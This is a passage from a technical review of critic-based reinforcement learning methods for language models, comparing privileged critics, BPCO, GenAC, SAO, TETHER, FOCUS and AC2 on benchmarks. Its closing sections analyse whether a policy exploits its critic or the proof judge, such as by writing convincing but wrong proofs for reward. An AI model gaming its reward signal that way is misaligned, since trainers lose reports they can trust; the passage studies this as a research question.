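The critic is used only during training, so developers can give it information that the policy must work without, such as the correct answer. Venkatraman and colleagues call such a critic a privileged value function. Their critic received the correct answer for the Reasoning Gym puzzles and the solved grid for Sudoku. For CodeIO, in which the policy predicts the inputs or outputs of programs, it received the three other answers to the same prompt and their rewards.

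Giving the critic extra information causes no bias at λ = 1 if that information is independent of the current token given the prefix, a condition that applies to any baseline. A reference solution meets this condition because it exists before the policy writes anything. The other answers meet it because the policy samples them independently. An answer's own later tokens and reward do not meet it, because they can depend on the current token. A critic given the reward would predict it exactly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

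In these three tasks, the extra information doesn't change the true value. The chance of success depends on the prefix and the policy, and the policy can't see the solved grid, so an ideal critic would make the same prediction with or without it. A real critic benefits because checking is easier than solving. To judge a half-filled Sudoku, an ordinary critic has to work out much of the puzzle, whereas one with the solved grid only has to compare cells.

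Training with the privileged critic gave the highest training reward in all four comparisons, which used a 4-billion-parameter policy. Its lead over the ordinary critic was largest on Sudoku, where the policy fills in one cell per turn and an attempt can run to 32,768 tokens, and smallest on Reasoning Gym with groups of eight answers. On CodeIO, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than a group mean, but the critic given the other answers as context did better than the group mean, and its lead grew during training. Explained variance also improved most on Sudoku and least on Reasoning Gym with groups, which is the pattern one would expect if less noisy updates caused the reward gains.

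These are training rewards, and faster learning on the training problems may not carry over to new ones. Qi and colleagues tested this on their 1,460 mathematics problems by giving the critic the reference answers. Training reward rose faster and explained variance was higher. Accuracy on AIME 2025 also rose faster, but it peaked earlier and then declined. The policy never saw the answers, so it can't have copied them. More likely, the better critic helped the policy fit a small set of problems sooner and begin overfitting sooner.

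Another way to use hidden information is self-distillation, which trains the policy to imitate a copy of itself that can see the answer. The copy may take steps that make sense only to someone who knows the answer, and the policy then learns those steps. A privileged critic at λ = 1 avoids this problem because it leaves the policy's objective unchanged.

### BPCO: keeping predictions and advantages in scale

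Qi and colleagues' full method, BPCO, combines optional privileged information with several smaller repairs. One keeps the critic's predictions within the range of possible rewards. If z is the output of the critic's last layer, the prediction is

V̂ = R_min + (R_max − R_min) · (1/2 + arctan(z)/π)

With rewards from 0 to 1, an output of 0 gives a prediction of 0.5, and an output of 100 gives 0.997.

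BPCO also drops a common step in PPO software that subtracts the batch mean from the advantages and rescales them to a standard deviation of 1. As the policy approaches its best performance, the true advantages shrink, and the updates should shrink with them. If the standard deviation of the advantages is 0.02, rescaling multiplies them by 50, along with any critic error they contain. Subtracting the mean can also turn a small positive advantage into a negative one.

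The method also needs a suitable limit on policy updates. On the 1,460 problems, ordinary PPO collapsed even at λ = 1, where the critic's errors can't bias the update, but the variant that limits the change in each token's probability was stable. So a collapse in PPO doesn't always mean that the critic has misdirected the policy.

Qi and colleagues' larger test used about 40,300 problems and answers of up to 24,000 tokens. BPCO sampled one answer per prompt and the group baseline sampled 16, with the same total number of answers. BPCO achieved higher training reward and AIME 2025 accuracy. It also beat a critic-based method that already used a λ of 1 for the critic and a length-adjusted λ for the policy. BPCO differed from that method only in bounding the critic's predictions and leaving the advantages unscaled, so these small changes account for the improvement. Removing the bound from a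 version with reference answers slowed learning and lowered AIME accuracy.

### GenAC: a critic that reasons before it predicts

An ordinary critic makes each prediction in a single forward pass, which has the same number of layers however hard the problem is. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that this limits its accuracy. Their argument comes from complexity theory:

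1. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve.
2. For some families of decision problems, computing the values is as hard as any problem in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps.
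3. Computer scientists widely believe that P contains problems outside TC⁰. If so, no single-pass critic can represent all of these values, however large it is.
4. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can solve every problem in P, provided that it can write enough of them.

This shows that hard cases exist, but not that ordinary mathematics problems are among them. The theorem behind the second step is about computing exact values for specially constructed problems, while a useful critic only needs a good approximation. The theorem also concerns the value of the best possible policy, whereas PPO's critic predicts the success of the current one. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the theory also allows the reasoning to get longer as the problem grows, while a practical critic has a limited budget, here 1,024 tokens.

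Their experiments support this argument more directly. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of a fixed 8-billion-parameter policy, then tested them on 14,190 prefixes with values estimated from 16 continuations each. As expected, single-pass critics had similar errors at every size. Their errors also varied sharply across ten training runs with different random seeds. A limit on what the critic can represent would affect every run, so this variation suggests that unstable training was also part of the problem. Critics that reasoned before predicting had lower errors, and these errors fell with model size and varied less between runs.

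In the GenAC method, the critic reads a partial answer, writes about 300 tokens of reasoning and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the software divides by 10. The critic's prompt also includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because a strong model may correctly finish a partial answer that a weak one would not.

The critic trains in two stages before the policy starts to learn. It first imitates reasoning that GPT-5 wrote about partial answers to 12,800 problems. Reinforcement learning then rewards each prediction v̂ with

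1 − (R − v̂)²

or with 0 if the output contains no valid number. On average, a critic earns the most by predicting the true chance of success. The table shows the mean squared error of its predictions.

| Critic | With information about the policy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, not trained for this task | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, not trained for this task | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after imitation | 0.137 | 0.164 |
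| Qwen3-8B-Base after both stages | 0.051 | 0.058 |

GPT-5 is good at mathematics but was a poor critic, because a critic has to predict what one particular model will do next. Imitation more than halved the untrained critic's error, and reinforcement learning then more than halved it again. Reinforcement learning alone reached an error of 0.056, so imitation wasn't essential for accuracy, but the length of the critic's reasoning fluctuated more without imitation.

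GenAC was also better at ranking. Given eight possible next segments, it picked the best one 33.2% of the time, compared with 20.4% for a single-pass critic and 12.5% for random guessing. Each segment's true value was estimated from 32 continuations, with a standard error of up to 0.09, so even a perfect critic would often have missed the segment labelled best.

These improvements in the critic led to only a small improvement in the policy. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, one GenAC run scored 51.9%. Three runs of VC-PPO averaged 50.9%, and three of GRPO averaged 50.0%. GenAC's lead over VC-PPO came entirely from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have 30 and 40 problems. On the other four benchmarks, VC-PPO averaged 0.2 points higher.

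The gain may be small because Shan and colleagues set λ to 1. In one of their examples, the policy wrongly dismisses a valid solution, and the critic's prediction drops from 0.6 to 0.1. At λ = 0, that step would have an advantage of −0.5. At λ = 1, if the final answer is wrong, the step has an advantage of −0.6, and so does any correct earlier step that started from a prediction of 0.6. The policy therefore never learned directly from GenAC's ability to find the mistake. Training with a lower λ would better test whether that ability is useful.

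GenAC also takes a lot of compute. Its critic generates about 300 tokens for every 120 tokens of the answer. Shan and colleagues estimate that each training step takes 2.1 times as much arithmetic as a PPO step. By their figures, a whole run, including pretraining, takes about 4.5 times as much as a GRPO run. Longer segments would reduce the compute but give the policy less detailed feedback.

### SAO: more preparation and faster updates

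Value pretraining kept answers from collapsing in VC-PPO. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained the critic on much more data. Their method, SAO, samples one answer per prompt, so it has no group mean to use as a baseline. They describe the extra pretraining as essential, but they don't report how much data they used or the results of a run without the extra pretraining.

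During reinforcement learning, SAO updates the critic twice for each policy update so that the critic can keep up with the policy. It also freezes the critic's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. The critic's gradients had been much larger than the policy's, and most of the instability came from those layers. SAO sets the critic's λ to 1 and adjusts the policy's λ to the answer's length so that about half of the final reward reaches the first token.

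SAO was developed for agents that use tools, so their answers contain text the policy didn't write, such as program output. When calculating GAE, SAO skips this text and links the last token before it to the first token after it.

Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to solve mathematics problems with Python:

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
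| Critic's attention layers not frozen | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| Mean of the last eight rewards for the prompt, no critic | 79.8% | 55.3% |
| GRPO with SAO's clipping rule | 93.5% | 70.8% |

Each critic change helped mainly on one benchmark. Freezing the attention layers added 6.7 points on AIME, or about two problems, but only 0.3 on BeyondAIME. SAO beat GRPO more consistently, by about four points on each of four mathematics benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software issues, SAO scored 29.8% and GRPO 27.0%.

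SAO's stability depends heavily on its clipping rule, which ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated them. GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps without this rule but trained stably with it. SAO has also worked at a much larger scale, in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

A critic's ability to adapt was clearer in a simulated writing task, where the rewarded style changed during training. SAO recovered faster after each change than a method whose baseline was the mean of the last 128 rewards. For a while after each change, most of those rewards still reflected the old preference.

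### Li²SAO: starting from a group mean

SAO's pretrained critic isn't public, so *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the method without it, using a 4-billion-parameter policy. After ten steps of critic-only training, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on mathematics problems and −5 on problems solved with Python. It reached zero, EVPO's break-even point, at about step 30 and step 36, respectively. At step 100 the policy was 9.9 and 6.0 points behind GRPO on AIME.

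Bai and colleagues attribute this slow start to the untrained critic, but that can't easily explain the whole gap in mathematics, where training accuracy fell behind only after about step 50, when explained variance was already positive. Part of the reason may be that explained variance compares the critic with a single constant, while GRPO uses a different baseline for each prompt, so a critic can be more accurate than the constant and still less accurate than the group mean.

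The proposed remedy, Li²SAO, begins with eight answers per prompt. The policy learns from the group mean as in GRPO, while the critic learns to predict how far each result will be above or below that mean. The critic can't reduce its error by recognising easy prompts, so it has to learn why some answers succeed where others fail. It trains only on the text after an answer has diverged from those with a different result. An additional loss trains it to rate correct answers above wrong ones at the end.

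Once the critic passes a readiness test for ten steps in a row, training switches permanently to one answer per prompt and GAE. The switch can't happen before step 60 and happens at step 150 at the latest. These are average scores on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026:

| Method | Mathematics, step 100 | Mathematics, step 500 | With Python, step 100 | With Python, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1% | 63.6% | 51.4% | 61.8% |
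| SAO without value pretraining | 25.2% | 61.9% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| Li²SAO | 42.5% | 67.0% | 52.2% | 64.6% |

Group sampling thus made up for the missing pretraining in these runs. But the readiness test checks the critic only at the last token. To pass, the critic must score the correct answer above the wrong one in at least 65% of pairs and explain more than 20% of the variance in results relative to the group mean. It could do this by recognising correct finished answers, even if its predictions partway through were poor. The switch also changes what the critic predicts from relative results to actual rewards, so at first its predictions should be too low by roughly each prompt's success rate.

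### TETHER: mixing two baselines

Instead of switching once, Venkatraman and colleagues' TETHER method mixes the group mean and the critic throughout training. Its baseline is

b = (1 − ρ) · B + ρ · V̂(sₜ)

where B is the mean reward of the other answers to the prompt and ρ, from 0 to 1, is the weight on the critic. Training starts with ρ at 0. After each batch, the software calculates which ρ would have predicted the rewards best and moves the current value 5% of the way towards it.

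EVPO also considers a blend of the two baselines but objects that the best weights depend on unknown true values. TETHER instead chooses the weights that best predict the rewards. Given enough data, these weights also bring the blend closest to the true values, because the chance variation in rewards, which neither baseline can predict, adds the same amount to the squared error of every blend. The result can be more accurate than either baseline alone. For example, if the two have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.19, an equal blend reduces that to 0.13.

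TETHER never applies a value of ρ to the batch used to calculate it. If it did, each answer's baseline would depend on its own reward. Suppose a batch contained just one answer, with a group mean of 0.3 and a critic prediction of 0.7. If the answer succeeded, the best-fitting baseline would be 0.7 and the advantage +0.3. If it failed, the best-fitting baseline would be 0.3 and the advantage −0.3. The two advantages would differ by 0.6 instead of 1, so the average update would be 40% too small. The more the group mean and the critic disagreed, the less the policy would learn from that prompt. In a batch of 128 answers, a single result barely changes ρ, so the bias would be much smaller, but waiting until the next batch to apply ρ removes it with almost no drawback.

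EVPO's switch doesn't meet this condition, because it uses a group's rewards to choose the baseline for the same answers. For example, if the critic rates two answers at 0.7 and 0.3 and only the first succeeds, explained variance is 0.64, so EVPO uses the critic and the first answer's baseline is 0.7. If only the second succeeds, explained variance is negative, so EVPO uses the group mean and the first answer's baseline is 0.5. The first answer's baseline therefore depends on its own result. The resulting bias is probably small in larger groups, where one result rarely changes the choice. EVPO could remove it by choosing each answer's baseline using only the other answers' rewards.

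TETHER reached a higher training reward than the critic alone on all four tasks that Venkatraman and colleagues tried. It also did better than the group mean on Reasoning Gym and on MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics proofs, and matched it on CodeIO. On Sudoku, it closed much, but not all, of the gap between the critic alone and the group mean.

Sudoku also ended with the highest ρ, although the critic alone did worst there. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that the Sudoku critic eventually became accurate, but that relying on it too early held the policy back. TETHER avoids this by starting from the group mean. EVPO may work better when the critic changes too quickly for a gradually adjusted ρ to keep up, or when batches are too small to estimate ρ well.

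### FOCUS: extra samples where the critic is weakest

VinePPO replaces the critic with continuations sampled at every step. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) keeps the critic and samples extra continuations only where they should reduce the critic's error most. The agents in *FOCUS* make long series of tool calls and periodically summarise their work to save space. The software can restart an agent from any of these summaries to sample another continuation.

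In the simplest case, where n continuations from such a point have finished with an average reward of Ḡ, FOCUS estimates its value as

(V̂ + n · Ḡ) / (1 + n)

If the critic predicts 0.8 but two continuations both fail, the estimate falls to 0.27. FOCUS then uses λ = 0, so the credit for each stretch of work is the difference between two of these corrected estimates. The results also become training targets for the critic.

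With a 9-billion-parameter policy and the same generation budget per step for every method, FOCUS scored 55.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions. GRPO scored 48.2% and VinePPO 46.6%. The 90% interval for FOCUS's lead over GRPO is 2.4 to 12.1 points. On DeonticBench, which tests legal reasoning, FOCUS scored 56.5%, GRPO 52.4% and VinePPO 49.4%. With a 27-billion-parameter policy, the lead over GRPO on DeonticBench was only 2.0 points, and its interval includes zero. None of these comparisons includes an ordinary critic, so they don't show how much the extra sampling improves on one.

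Some environments allow value estimates that take less compute. For games such as 2048 and Sokoban, *ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained critic with a random player that continues from each position many times. Using the 4-billion-parameter language model itself to play on would take too long, because it needs 3 to 6 seconds per move. The estimates reflect how well a random player would do, which is usually worse than the policy would do, but they can still help if they rank positions in roughly the right order.

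### AC2: learning without waiting for the final reward

AC2 is the strongest test so far of how much training can rely on a critic. FOCUS and CARL also use λ = 0, but they run every attempt to completion. AC2 usually stops after 10,000 tokens and compares the critic's predictions for 16 continuations of the same partial proof.

Wen and colleagues use one 4-billion-parameter model as both policy and critic. The software interrupts the proof and prompts the model to predict how much credit the attempt will earn, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the policy has solved the problem before, the prompt includes that earlier proof. Including it lowered the critic's error at all four checkpoints tested.

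AC2's critic can introduce bias even though the earlier proof is independent of the tokens being judged, because AC2 uses the critic's predictions in place of the reward. For example, a critic might prefer continuations that resemble the earlier proof over an equally valid approach. AC2 therefore needs an accurate critic, and it checks accuracy with a readiness test. The critic's average error over the last five training steps must be below 0.20, and its most recent error on the problem must be below 0.18. The policy must also have solved the problem once, because a critic could otherwise pass the test on an unsolved problem by always predicting 0, which wouldn't help choose between continuations. The critic's average error first fell below 0.20 at step 7, and by step 200 about 70% of the sampled problems were ready.

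The test is less strict than it looks, for two reasons. First, it compares the critic's prediction at the start of the continuations with their average score, but the policy learns from the differences between the critic's predictions at their ends. A critic could get the average right and still favour the wrong continuations. Second, a problem marked ready stays ready permanently, even after a bad audit. These regular audits of ready problems only give the critic real scores to learn from.

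Judging the end of a long chunk is easier than predicting from its start. At step 80, direct predictions at the start were off by 0.211 on average, while the mean of the scores at the ends of 16 continuations was off by 0.065. Some of those continuations had finished by the end of the chunk, so they had real scores. Where the critic had to score all 16, the error was 0.106.

AC2 scored 20.57% and GRPO 18.50%, but this two-point lead is uncertain because each score is based on 16 attempts at each of 60 problems and has a standard error of up to about 1.3 points. When Wen and colleagues counted only the best of 16 attempts, both methods levelled off at about the same score. AC2 may therefore have made the policy more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, without helping it solve many new ones.

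The saving in compute is more impressive. AC2 passed GRPO's best score with 2.5 times less compute for generating text. It needed 90 steps instead of 120, a factor of 1.3, and generated less text per step, a factor of 1.9. The 2.5 figure excludes the compute used for the critic's predictions, the judging and the parameter updates. Wen and colleagues also tried GRPO from stored partial proofs, with every continuation run to completion. This was far less efficient than AC2, so the stored proofs alone don't explain the saving.

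A simpler version of early stopping, with no audits and only one continuation per prefix, performed about as well as the full method. It used the critic's prediction at the prefix as the baseline, so errors in that prediction added only noise. AC2 can't measure the critic's error on a problem it has never seen, so it has to return to the same problems several times. For now, this makes it unsuitable for training that visits each problem only once.

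### Noise or exploitation in AC2?

If the policy were exploiting the critic, the critic should increasingly overrate the policy's continuations. Wen and colleagues measured the critic's errors at four points in the main run. The table covers groups in which the critic had to score all 16 continuations.

| Training step | Average size of the error | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.218 | +0.183 |
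| 57 | 0.107 | +0.026 |
| 80 | 0.106 | −0.018 |
| 160 | 0.126 | −0.066 |

The critic considerably overestimated the policy's work at step 40 but slightly underestimated it later. Until step 42, a bug disabled the requirement that the policy must have solved a problem once, which may have contributed to the early error. The overestimate didn't grow, which is some evidence against exploitation in the main run. This isn't conclusive, because the problems differed between checkpoints and any overestimate shared by all 16 continuations cancels out anyway.

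Errors in comparing continuations matter more. At step 80, advantages based on the critic had a modest correlation of 0.39 with advantages based on final scores. Even exact values would not have given a correlation of 1, because a final score is a noisy measure of how promising a continuation was after 10,000 tokens.

The two weaker versions of AC2 whose scores fell are closer to the failure that exploitation would cause. Without the readiness test for individual problems, the score fell by only half a point, well within sampling error. A comparable run with the test provides better evidence, because it scored about two points higher by step 40. But that run started from the original model, while the version without the test branched off from the main run at step 20, so the test was not the only difference between them.

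With chunks of 2,000 tokens, the score fell by about three points, which is harder to explain as sampling error. However, the shorter chunks also let the software cut stored proofs every 2,000 tokens instead of every 10,000, so chunk length alone may not have caused the drop.

Exploitation and noise would both lower the score, so neither run can distinguish them. Comparing the critic's predictions with real scores on new continuations would, because only exploitation should make the predictions drift upwards while the real scores don't rise. Wen and colleagues don't report this comparison for either run, although the run with short chunks kept its audits and so should have produced the necessary real scores.

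The policy might also have exploited the judge, a language model that scored finished proofs. The judge had a reference solution and a grading guide when scoring the benchmark, but it had neither during training. A policy that learned to write convincing but wrong proofs would earn more reward in training and do worse on the benchmark, even with a perfect critic.

The score can also fall when AC2 relies on its critic as usual. In another run, Wen and colleagues kept the readiness test and the 10,000-token chunks but stored only correct proofs for later use. The score reached 17.35% at step 60, slightly ahead of the main run, then fell to 14.67% by step 110. That drop is almost as large as the one with short chunks, so a falling score alone is weak evidence that a policy has exploited its critic.
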